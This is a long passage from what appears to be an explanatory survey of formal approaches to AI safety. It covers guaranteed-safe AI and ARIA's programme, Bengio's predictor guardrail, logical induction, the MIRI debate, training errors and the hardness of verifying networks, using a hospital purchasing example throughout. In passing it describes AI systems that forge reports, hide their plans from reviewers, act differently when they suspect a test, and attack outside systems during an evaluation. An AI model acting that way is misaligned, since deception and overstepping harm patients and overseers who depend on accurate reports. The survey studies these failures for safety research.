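| 5 | AI systems write the parts and people audit all of them | Separate rules for stock, records and the veto |
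| 6 | People write formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | A full formal account of harm to patients |

Level 3 is enough to exclude plan D, and the staff can read the rule. But a rule about stock doesn't protect the pharmacist's veto. At level 4 the formula could cover both the stock and the veto, if the network recognises harm in situations unlike its training examples. A badly executed level 6 could easily be worse than a good level 3.

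World models also come in levels, from black-box simulators, through causal models that experts have audited, to abstractions formally derived from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require, at a minimum, verifying the system with tests that have a known bound on what they leave uncovered. Whether anyone can verify a large trained network to that standard is a separate question.

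One objection is that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because disrupting a hospital's supplies takes much less foresight than guaranteeing that they will arrive, and because people may not be able to read a model inside an AI system.

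People are especially hard to model. The proposal is to list the ways a person might behave, without probabilities, and check the policy against each of them. A longer list covers more of what people might actually do, but makes it harder to find a policy that passes. No policy passes if the list lets the pharmacist throw away the stock. But if the list leaves out her approving orders without reading them, the proof doesn't cover a common failure.

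Another critic doubted that verification could handle such a large space of states and actions. Dalrymple, who sets out his plan in *A list of core AI safety problems*, replied in its discussion that a computer can find a valid bound on the probability in finite time. The bound might be too loose to justify using the system, but then the system would stay confined, so the failure would make it less useful without making it unsafe. He agreed that existing methods won't scale well, and thinks the hard part is creating a good language for building world models.

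### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led the programme at first. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

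ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. General-purpose models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. He also said he would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants. The £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for modelling and proof.

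The programme later dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity its main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient.

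Its results by mid-2026 were mostly groundwork. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved, and begun working with companies on applications. This work is close to the hospital's problem, but it hasn't yet produced a system that buys drugs under a guarantee. The planned tools would let many AI agents write software and proofs that it is correct, while people audit the specifications.

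The new direction has good precedent in an earlier American programme, which produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall, which controls the traffic between computers, as one product. Its specification states which messages may pass, so nobody has to define harm to a patient. This makes success more likely, but success would therefore provide little evidence about guarantees for an AI system acting freely in a hospital. Ammann notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to get right.

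### When theories disagree

In the hospital example, someone had to decide which failure rates the world model allows. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) derives bounds on the probability of harm when many theories of the world are possible. Each theory predicts the probability that an action will cause harm. If the true theory is among them, the highest prediction is at least as high as the true probability. A system that rejects every action for which the highest prediction exceeds δ therefore never takes an action whose true probability of harm exceeds δ.

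Suppose the hospital has three theories about plan D, and weights each by how well it explains the data and how plausible it was beforehand.

| Theory | Weight | Chance that plan D harms a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers are reliable | 90% | 0.1% |
| Suppliers sometimes fail | 9% | 2% |
| A major supplier is about to collapse | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average is 0.77%, so a system that applies a 1% limit to the average approves plan D. A system that applies the same limit to the most pessimistic theory's estimate, which is 50%, rejects it. But a large committee will contain a theory that predicts disaster from any action, including plan A, so the second system would reject every action.

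The weights offer a way out. The average can't be lower than the true theory's weight times its predicted probability of harm, so

true probability of harm ≤ average ÷ weight of the true theory.

If the true theory has a weight of at least 9%, the bound is 0.77%/0.09 = 8.6%. The hospital could instead ignore theories with weights below 5% and use the most pessimistic of the rest, which gives 2%. Plan D fails either way. Bengio's results also bound the true probability of harm by a quantity that a computer could in principle estimate, given enough power to approximate the weights.

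Data are less useful for judging the risk of rare events. If plan D had often been harmless in the past, a theory that predicts harm half the time would quickly lose weight. But a theory that predicts harm only when a major supplier collapses would lose no weight from years without such a collapse, so its weight would depend largely on how plausible the hospital initially considered it.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

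Someone or something has to estimate all these probabilities, and a system that wanted plan E to go ahead could understate the risk. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is a predictor that doesn't want anything. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes how training could produce one.

Bengio and colleagues would first rewrite the training data to separate claims from facts. A shortage report becomes "the purchasing office reported a shortage on 3 March", which leaves open whether there was a shortage. The predictor learns to assign a probability to statements such as "there was a shortage", given the data. If the report was forged, the predictor has to explain it and has no reason to repeat it as true. Training must also not reward the predictor for what happens after people use a prediction, a requirement they call consequence-invariance.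 This excludes training on user approval, which would reward predictions for their effect on people.

Ordinary software then uses the predictor as a guardrail. It compares the probability of harm if the system acts or answers with the probability if the system abstains, and blocks the output if the log-odds of harm rise by more than a threshold α. For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). Going from 0.5% to 1% and going from one in a million to two in a million each raise the log-odds by about 0.7, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 blocks both.

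The 2026 paper goes beyond the earlier bound by considering whether training might produce a dangerous predictor, and its main theorem is that this is unlikely under certain assumptions. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose that hiding plan E takes 40 wrong answers, and that an untrained predictor gets each of them wrong in the necessary way half the time. If the errors are independent, about one untrained predictor in a trillion is dangerous, and consequence-invariant training does not directly favour such predictors.

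That figure depends mostly on the wrong answers being independent. If a predictor has learned to treat any document on hospital letterhead as true, that one flaw could produce all 40 wrong answers. Bengio and colleagues don't assume literal independence, but they do assume that dangerous predictors are rare before training and that training doesn't concentrate on them by accident. They argue for both assumptions, but nobody has yet tested either on a predictor of this kind.

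The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse accurate predictions. It measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so a hazard that can't be inferred from the data doesn't count. The paper specifies what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the predictor as one layer of protection, alongside independent checks and operational controls.

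### Whether plan D causes harm

All these bounds leave "harm" undefined. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal definition along the lines of work by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern. It uses a causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and can be rerun with one value changed. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and a default utility represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

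We can apply this to the hospital by rescaling true value so that plan E scores 0 and plan C scores 1. Plan A then scores 0.982 and plan D scores 0.953. If the default is plan A, plan D causes harm, because its outcome is below the default and doing nothing would have been better. If the default is plan C, doing nothing is harmful too. If shortages are so common that the hospital sets the default at 0.95, plan D is harmless. The definition makes the reasoning exact only after someone has chosen the default.

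These scores also treat the damage as certain, but plan D changes the odds for many patients. Suppose that 1,000 emergency patients a year need the drugs, and that 10 of them die with full stock and 13 die under plan D. The plan may have killed 3 people and saved no one. If it also changed which patients got the remaining drugs, it may have killed 13 people and saved all 10 who would otherwise have died. Both possibilities are consistent with the death rates, so the number of people harmed could be anything from 3 to 13. Richens and colleagues measure harm as the expected loss compared with a default action, without subtracting gains, so the death rates alone don't determine that measure either.

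A safety specification may do better to limit the probability of harm than to ask who was harmed. Ammann gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Plan D raises each patient's risk of death from 1% to 1.3%, so a limit of 0.1 percentage points on the increase would exclude it whichever story is true. The choice of scale matters, though, because the same increase raises the log-odds by only 0.27. A guardrail with α = 0.5 would allow plan D if it were applied to one patient at a time, and would have to be applied to the whole group to exclude it.

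The protection a risk limit gives also depends on the period it covers. Suppose the emergency stock matters only if a supplier fails, which has a 2% chance of happening each month, and that a patient dies whenever one does. Plan D then has a 2% chance of killing someone in the first month, 22% within a year and 52% within three years. Every month, the plan meets a specification that allows a 5% risk over the next month. It fails a specification that applies the same limit over three years, but checking this requires a model that can predict three years ahead. Dalrymple proposes shutting systems down on a timer so that people can change course. This limits how long a bad policy runs, but the shelves may still be empty after the system has stopped, so the specification has to cover a longer period than the timer.

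### A few bright lines

Dalrymple proposes to specify only the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. The specification should imply that some of the worst things stay limited and everyone keeps a minimum of good things, such as enough resources to maintain their previous standard of living. He compares this with the law, which has reduced many bad things by drawing increasingly formal lines around them. Success would give people time to work on the harder problem of deciding what they want.

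He accepts that even the absence of catastrophe is hard to specify, because someone has to connect human concepts to physical causes. In the hospital example, the rule "at least 14 days' supply of every listed drug" excludes plan D without any theory of harm. The rule also has to require that the drugs haven't expired and that nobody has falsified the count, but these are ordinary facts that people can check.

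He also adds safeguards against excessive effort. A system that gets a higher score for every reduction in risk always has a reason to seek more power, so he would cap the score at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98%. He would also lower the score as the world departs from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. This penalty could give the system a reason to control people so that they behave as expected. To prevent that, he would keep its world model highly uncertain about human behaviour, so that interfering with people doesn't help.

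A critic replied that bright lines may not exist for one kind of catastrophe, in which AI-generated persuasion makes everyone effectively insane. To distinguish such persuasion from a good argument, the specification would seem to need an account of human values or of sound reasoning, which the approach was supposed to avoid. Dalrymple answered that his system would never have to persuade anyone. It would produce a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification, and the penalty for changing the world would steer it away from propaganda. He conceded that someone could deliberately remove that protection. The critic still didn't see how the penalty could forbid propaganda while permitting useful work, since any useful action also changes what people do. Nobody has proposed a way to check a population's judgement that is comparable to checking a rule about drug stocks by counting what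 is on the shelf.

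## Formal standards for good reasoning, and the dispute over their use

Limits on the probability of catastrophe depend on someone's estimates, and a system with harmless aims can still estimate badly. Some researchers have therefore looked for criteria for how a system reasons, whatever its aims. The best-developed of these covers mathematical claims, including claims about what a computer program will do.

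### Betting against a reasoner

Suppose the hospital has a program that predicts drug shortages. The purchasing system has the program's code and all its data, but a run takes a week and the order is due today. The code and data determine the prediction, and the system lacks only the time to compute it. Researchers call this logical uncertainty.

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematical facts that a reasoner hasn't yet worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires a conclusion to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, and nobody who has to calculate can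 meet that standard.

Their weaker standard treats probabilities as prices. On each day n, the reasoner gives every mathematical sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process slowly publishes proofs. A "world" labels every sentence true or false, and it is "plausible" on day n if its labels are consistent with everything proved so far under the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

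A trader looks at the prices and places orders. The time it takes to work out its strategy for day n may grow only as a polynomial in n, such as n³, and not as fast as 2ⁿ. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

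For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could have lost is the $4.50 it had spent by day 9. By day 100 it has spent $50 on shares worth $100, and its gains keep growing, so the reasoner fails.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or disproves. Suppose it buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents each and 10 of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. If a proof then shows that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

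### What follows from the criterion

Many properties of good reasoning follow because a reasoner without them would lose money. For instance, prices must settle down, because if the price of φ kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. Similar arguments show that the price of every provable sentence approaches 1 and that the final prices obey the laws of probability.

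The reasoner also learns patterns before anyone proves the individual cases. For example, the shortage program might always print 0, 1 or 2, even though nobody can prove this in general and each run takes longer than the last. The sentence "Run n prints 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but slow to check. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability the reasoner assigns to the nth such sentence on day n approaches 1, however long the run takes. Similarly, if the digits of π are as unpredictable as they look, the reasoner comes to assign a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7".

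Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that researchers had wanted from reasoning of this kind. No algorithm could have all 17, because some of them conflict. They designed their algorithm so that a computer can run it and nobody can exploit it in practice. Those are two of the 17 properties, and ten more followed from them. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something real about reasoning.

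However, the guarantees concern only the long run. A trader's gains over a finite number of days are finite, so a reasoner could post absurd prices for a million days and still meet the criterion. No finite record of its prices could show whether it meets the criterion. The criterion also does not rule out any of the harms in the hospital example. A system that met it and maximised savings would still choose plan E, perhaps with better forecasts of whether the forgery will work.

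The criterion may be too strict in one respect. If a reasoner could start with its final probabilities and post them every day, some trader could make unlimited gains against them. The criterion therefore restricts how beliefs change over time as well as where they end up. Relaxing it to admit the final probabilities seems to gain little, because apparently no new algorithm would then qualify for every possible source of proofs.

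### Why the algorithm is so slow

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can meet the criterion by constructing an algorithm. On each day it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient trader.
2. It gives each trader a range of budgets and scales down any order that could exceed them.
3. It adds the orders together, with less weight for larger budgets and for traders further down the list. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, this combined trader could too.
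4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day in any world.

The combined trader then gains at most $1 in total (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), so no trader on the list can exploit the prices.

Suitable prices always exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy it below that price and sell it otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling would leave no stable price, but one that changes its orders gradually must pass through a price at which it does neither.

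Step 4 is a brute-force search. The algorithm tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of true and false for the sentences involved. With only 30 sentences, that is 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations for each list, and the number of traders grows every day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". The uncomputable bounds are at least as serious a problem for the hospital as the runtime, because there is no general method for working out how long its staff must wait before the prices are any good.

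*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, calls it a partial solution. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the source of the universal prior that manipulators might exploit. No computer can run Solomonoff's theory, but its basic method of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning.

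### The case for understanding reasoning first

The safety argument for such work comes from MIRI, where Garrabrant and his co-authors worked. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that testing can't justify confidence in a system more capable than its designers. It cites an experiment in which an evolutionary search meant to design an oscillator turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed that solution.

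In their view, justified confidence requires a precise account of the problem the system should solve and a precise account of why this particular system should be expected to solve it. The second account has to wait until the system exists, but researchers can work on the first now.

Soares and Fallenstein draw an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a position doesn't determine the next move in the way that each step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of all possible continuations and works backwards from the results. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea explains why a practical program's shortcuts work. Soares and Fallenstein want the same kind of foundation for general intelligence. They accept that practice has often come before theory, but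 think that having the theory first matters when mistakes can kill people.

Logical uncertainty is one of four topics in the part of their agenda that deals with how a system reasons and decides. Another is how a system should model a world that contains it, and a third is decision theory. If a program plays a game against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and can recommend betraying it, although both programs will make the same move. The last topic is how a system can trust a more intelligent successor. The system can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, because if it could predict them all, the successor wouldn't be more intelligent.

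### Four arguments under one name

MIRI called the work on these four topics "highly reliable agent design". *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) found that supporters and critics of this work often had different arguments in mind, and distinguished four arguments.

| Argument | What the research would provide | An objection |
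|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful insights, for example into how flawed decision procedures fail | The insights may speed up dangerous AI as well |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of reasoning and agency, with or without a finished theory | Loose concepts may not support conclusions about real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe system from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory |
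| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what *any* advanced system will do | The same, and the theory must also cover systems nobody understands |

Only the incidental utility argument leaves open how this research compares with other safety work. Supporters of the other arguments claim that this research is the most important kind of safety work, and that people can't align AI systems more intelligent than themselves without it.

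A theory that supports precise specification would let someone build the hospital a purchasing system whose reasoning its engineers understand. A theory that supports prediction would let the engineers assess any system a supplier offers, including an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although critics seemed to attribute that position to MIRI's researchers. The independent researcher John Wentworth did defend it.

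The safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that theories of rationality will stay too imprecise to build on. An imprecise theory can be useful when someone applies it directly, but errors accumulate as people build layers of theory on top of it. Logical induction is a partial answer, since it is a precise theory with many proved consequences. But it covers only one part of reasoning, and nobody has yet built a practical system on it, so it supports the case for deconfusion much better than the case for precise specification.

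### Dewey's doubts

The most detailed criticism came from Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI a grant. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning are unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that this research would prevent them.

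His main reason was that these terms probably wouldn't describe early advanced systems. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The closest existing theories were Solomonoff's and AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer can run, and neither seemed applicable in practice. Even if a practical system could approximate the ideal, the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. The analogy with chess is weakest here, because a chess program can search part of Shannon's tree, but nobody knows which part of a logical inductor to keep.

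Dewey also noted that few AI researchers were persuaded. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers admired parts of the work, but overall they gave the impression that the research would do little to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey recognised that MIRI's distance from universities might partly explain this. He thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, but philosophers had largely ignored it too. However, AI researchers had taken up other topics from MIRI, such as correctability, which made poor communication a less convincing explanation.

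Because of these two concerns, he thought there was about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned systems if it matured and little other alignment work took place.

Dewey then compared it with an alternative based largely on Christiano's work, in which a system learns to reason from human examples and feedback. To forge a shortage report, such a system would have to reach the decision through steps that people endorse. It could also consult people more in unfamiliar situations. Dewey thought this approach suited existing machine learning and didn't require researchers to foresee and formalise every problem of reasoning. The comparison lowered his credence to around 10%.

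These figures were his personal judgement in 2017, and he expected parts of his analysis to be wrong. He still wanted enough of the research to continue for people to find out whether he was mistaken, and thought MIRI was about the right size for that.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares of MIRI accepted much of Dewey's summary but objected to the idea that any minor mistake would be catastrophic. He expected advanced systems to contain plenty of harmless bugs, and didn't think their code had to be proven safe. He worried about early design decisions that look small and are hard to undo. For example, in the 1970s the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

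He also denied that each research topic had to correspond to a particular disaster. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will face it, and developers who understand that reasoning can better direct it. He expected the work to help with many foreseeable failures, including systems with an incentive to mislead their programmers. That is plausible, but such a broad justification makes the research hard to evaluate because no particular failure would count against it, so Dewey's demand for an example from a real system was reasonable.

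Another participant in the discussion suggested temporal logic as a more modest model. When two programs edit the same stock record, one may overwrite the other's changes, or each may wait forever for the other. Engineers use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a program that requests the record will eventually get it", and to check a design against them. These requirements don't cover memory use or screen layout, but they make one difficult part of the design much easier. A standard for reasoning could likewise be useful without describing the whole system.

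One critic thought Christiano's approach might look more promising only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise as code. He added that Solomonoff's theory and logical inductors have reliability problems similar to those of machine learning, which MIRI would also have to solve.

### Was verification ever the aim?

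Supporters disagreed about what the work was for. *My take on agent foundations* (Zhu, 2018) argued that the criterion is the important part of logical induction, and that the slow algorithm matters mainly because it shows that the criterion can be met. An aligned system might meet the criterion while working quite differently from that algorithm internally. Zhu hoped that people could formally verify such properties even for systems made of neural networks.

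On this view, the criterion exactly defines what it means to avoid permanent mistakes, because a permanent mistake is a pattern from which some trader could profit for ever. This holds only for patterns that an efficient trader can find. The criterion also does not determine whether a system will be mistaken next month, which a hospital using the system would want to know.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that a key motivation was conceptual clarity, not formal verification. He compared AI developers to people trying to build a space rocket before anyone had invented calculus. Calculus may help them verify parts of the rocket, but it mainly helps them understand what they are doing. The 2014 agenda supports Bensinger's account of the history. In it, Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification because other researchers were already working on it. But they also wanted to know precisely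 why a practical system would solve its problem, and a verified criterion would be one way to find out.

### Competence at philosophy

Zhu also wanted to use these criteria for a larger goal, formalising competence at philosophy. Such a standard would help anyone who relies on idealised deliberation, because Christiano's simulated person has to do centuries of philosophy well with nobody to check the result. Zhu compares philosophy to science with very sparse and noisy data. The data are intuitions about what a concept should mean, and a theory succeeds if it fits many of them simply. Zhu's example of success is the logical induction criterion, which yields most of the 17 properties on the list.

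A critic answered that MIRI was *doing* philosophy, not explaining how to do it, and that even if it solved every problem on its agenda, it couldn't build a system that was good at philosophy. Somebody might discover a method for doing philosophy but be unable to carry it out efficiently. And a robot whose excellent philosophy module was connected only to a loudspeaker would describe rational action perfectly but not act on it.

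The critic's best point was that people start from different intuitions, which serve as the data, and that having good ones seems to be a large part of competence. Mathematicians can agree that a reasoner shouldn't price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, but they have no comparable agreement about what a hospital owes its patients. Even with a formal test of fit, someone would still have to choose the intuitions.

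### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Much of the credence Dewey did give to MIRI's research came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems of 2026 are still trained neural networks, which supports his doubt about whether the theory would apply. But researchers still study formal ideals of reasoning, and in 2025 they were still arguing about whether the universal prior could be manipulated.

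Dewey's preferred alternative has also had difficulties. The programming system that wrote "let's hack" only learned from training to hide its plans, so people's disapproval of its visible reasoning didn't ensure that it reasoned acceptably. This case fits two earlier predictions. Soares expected failures that included incentives to mislead programmers, and Dewey expected informative failures to appear before systems became extremely powerful.

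In their 2026 proposal, Bengio and colleagues combine the two approaches by judging a trained predictor against an ideal reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for a similar use, in which scientists relate practical approximations to an ideal whose behaviour they understand. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little computing power, a kind of limitation that a theory of logical uncertainty addresses. Logical induction can't yet cover these mistakes, because a guardrail has to decide on today's order and its criterion allows today's probabilities to be arbitrarily bad.

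## Whether a trained system meets the criterion

Logical induction is a standard for an ideal reasoner, and most of the theorems about assistance and correctability also concern ideal agents. They apply to a neural network only if someone shows that the network meets the criterion. A network's policy comes from training. A developer chooses a structure that can have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training program gradually changes the weights until the network scores well on examples. Even if the hospital could turn a perfect criterion into a training score, this process might find a network that scores well on the examples without meeting the criterion.

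### What training leaves open

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that training produces a system that satisfies its objective. If L(f) is the average loss of a system f in real use, where lower is better, the assumption is that the trained system has the lowest L(f) of all possible systems. Maier and colleagues argue that this is almost never true. In the invented example below, the loss is the share of orders that break the hospital's criterion.

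| System | Orders that break the criterion |
|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0% |
| Best network of the chosen size | 0.1% |
| Network that fits the hospital's records best | 0.5% |
| Network that training produces | 0.4% |

A network of limited size can't represent every policy, which causes an approximation error of 0.1 percentage points. The hospital's records are finite and partly unrepresentative, which adds an estimation error of 0.4 points. Training also stops before it finds the network that fits the records best, which results in an optimisation error of −0.1 points. This error can be negative because a network that fits old records a little less closely can do better on new orders. Maier and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that none of the three errors can be negative, but their conclusion still holds, because the total can't be negative and is zero only if the trained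 system is as good as the best possible one.

The estimation error matters most for safety. A purchasing system that reads 40 yes-or-no facts can face about a trillion situations, and a million training records cover at most one in a million of them. An enormous number of policies fit every record but differ in other situations. Training favours simple patterns, which is why networks usually cope with new cases, but the simple pattern may be the wrong one. Maier and colleagues mention a vision model that learned to associate insects with foliage and failed when insects appeared on other backgrounds. Similarly, if the pharmacist was on duty in every training record, the rules "leave the veto alone" and "leave the veto alone while the pharmacist is logged in" fit the records equally well.

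Harder optimisation can make such a gap worse. Suppose a developer trains 100,000 networks, and 100 of them have a flaw that adds 50 points to their training score, while real differences in quality rarely exceed 10 points. Picking at random from the higher-scoring half gives the developer a flawed network 0.2% of the time, while picking from the top 100 always does. Maier and colleagues cite theorems, proved for particular families of distributions, in which the outcome depends on whether extreme values are more common in the gap or in true value. Since nobody can measure the gap, they treat the worse case, in which extreme values are more common in the gap, as a plausible default and call for a principled limit on optimisation. Not knowing which case applies is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the worse case holds.

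A weak criterion also requires less than their assumption does, since a network can be far from optimal and still never disable the veto. Training errors therefore don't show that a network violates such a criterion, but they do mean that someone has to check whether it does.

### Learned aims

A network may also learn to search for actions that achieve an aim, and that aim might agree with the criterion only in training. Researchers call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and call the problem of making its aim match the training objective "inner alignment". In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported on AI agents that had attacked another company's systems during a test in July. It found that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked.

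*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* identifies the core problem as the lack of a formal connection between the training objective and the learned aim from which researchers could derive a guarantee. A rich space of possible networks contains some harmful ones. Training confines the result to the tiny part of that space that scores very well, but some harmful networks will score very well too. Training could therefore produce a harmful network. This argument doesn't establish how likely that is, and nobody knows how to prove that it is unlikely.

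Favouring simplicity may not exclude such networks. A planner seems to need an aim and a planning method on top of a model of the world, but a system that predicts what suppliers and pharmacists will do already has to represent people who pursue aims, so it may need very little extra to pursue one itself. Penalising slow computation may not exclude them either. In one standard measure, doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit to a program's description, so a calculation that takes a million times longer adds only about 20 bits to the penalty. A designer can raise the penalty, but a purchasing system that runs for months could spread a harmful calculation over that whole time.

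*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* also discusses a method that does allow a proof. The system keeps, say, the 100 best hypotheses, acts only when they all agree, and otherwise asks people for feedback. If at least one hypothesis is harmless and always right, a harmful one can only agree with it or block the decision. For the hospital, this could mean training 100 networks from different starting points. But if the pharmacist was on duty in all the records, all 100 might learn the wrong rule about her veto, and the proof would not apply.

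### Searching for inputs that cause failure

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes adversarial training as the most common way to reduce risk in current AI systems. A "red team" of testers looks for failures and the developer trains the system on them, much as in Christiano's procedure for learning with catastrophes. The method works on networks of any size because the testers only have to run them.

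Finding a failure in testing proves that the system violates the criterion, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the system meets it. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and is catastrophic on an input outside the set. The theorem doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a policy, but testing can also miss ordinary failures. For example, if the Nth kind of failure turns up after 2ᴺ seconds of running the system, a year of testing finds 24 kinds, but a thousand hospitals that then use the system for a year will encounter 34.

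Outsiders may also search harder for failures than the red team did, and a capable system might behave well whenever it suspects a test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore proposes treating a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe attempts to refute it. By this standard, the 0.1% of test cases that a system fails are more informative than its 99.9% score.

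### Proving that no such input exists

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny network reads a number x between 0 and 1 and disables the veto if a − 2b exceeds 0.8, where

a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5).

A quick check bounds each unit separately. Because a is at most 1 and b is at least 0, the score is at most 1, which proves nothing useful. A more careful check splits the problem into two cases. If x is at most 0.5, then b is 0 and the score is x, which is at most 0.5. If x is larger, the score is x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which is below 0.5. The network therefore does not disable the veto for any of the infinitely many values of x.

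Each unit that can be on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 units can produce about a billion. Yao grants that tools of this kind have shown promise on specific, bounded problems. No known method avoids this growth in general, for reasons given in several hardness results.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists the main results on how hard verification is. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means anyone can quickly confirm a bad input once they have one, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that making the network narrow doesn't by itself help. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder still. For a simplified version in which each step attends to only one position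 in the text, verifying simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory a checker needs can grow exponentially too.

Yao proves that deciding whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The checker has to establish that no input leads to unsafe behavior. His proof builds a policy from a logical formula so that the policy is safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. A fast method for checking policies would therefore give a fast method for checking formulas, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

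Yao extends the theorem to a permitted error rate ε, but only if ε is smaller than the system's smallest possible nonzero error rate. With 40 yes-or-no facts and all situations equally likely, that limit is 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The limit shrinks as systems grow, and at 30 facts it is already below one in a billion. By Yao's own formula, a tolerance of one in a billion therefore falls outside the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system, although he claims it falls within it. Checking a rate of one in a billion by sampling would take about three billion runs, which is demanding but not impossible.

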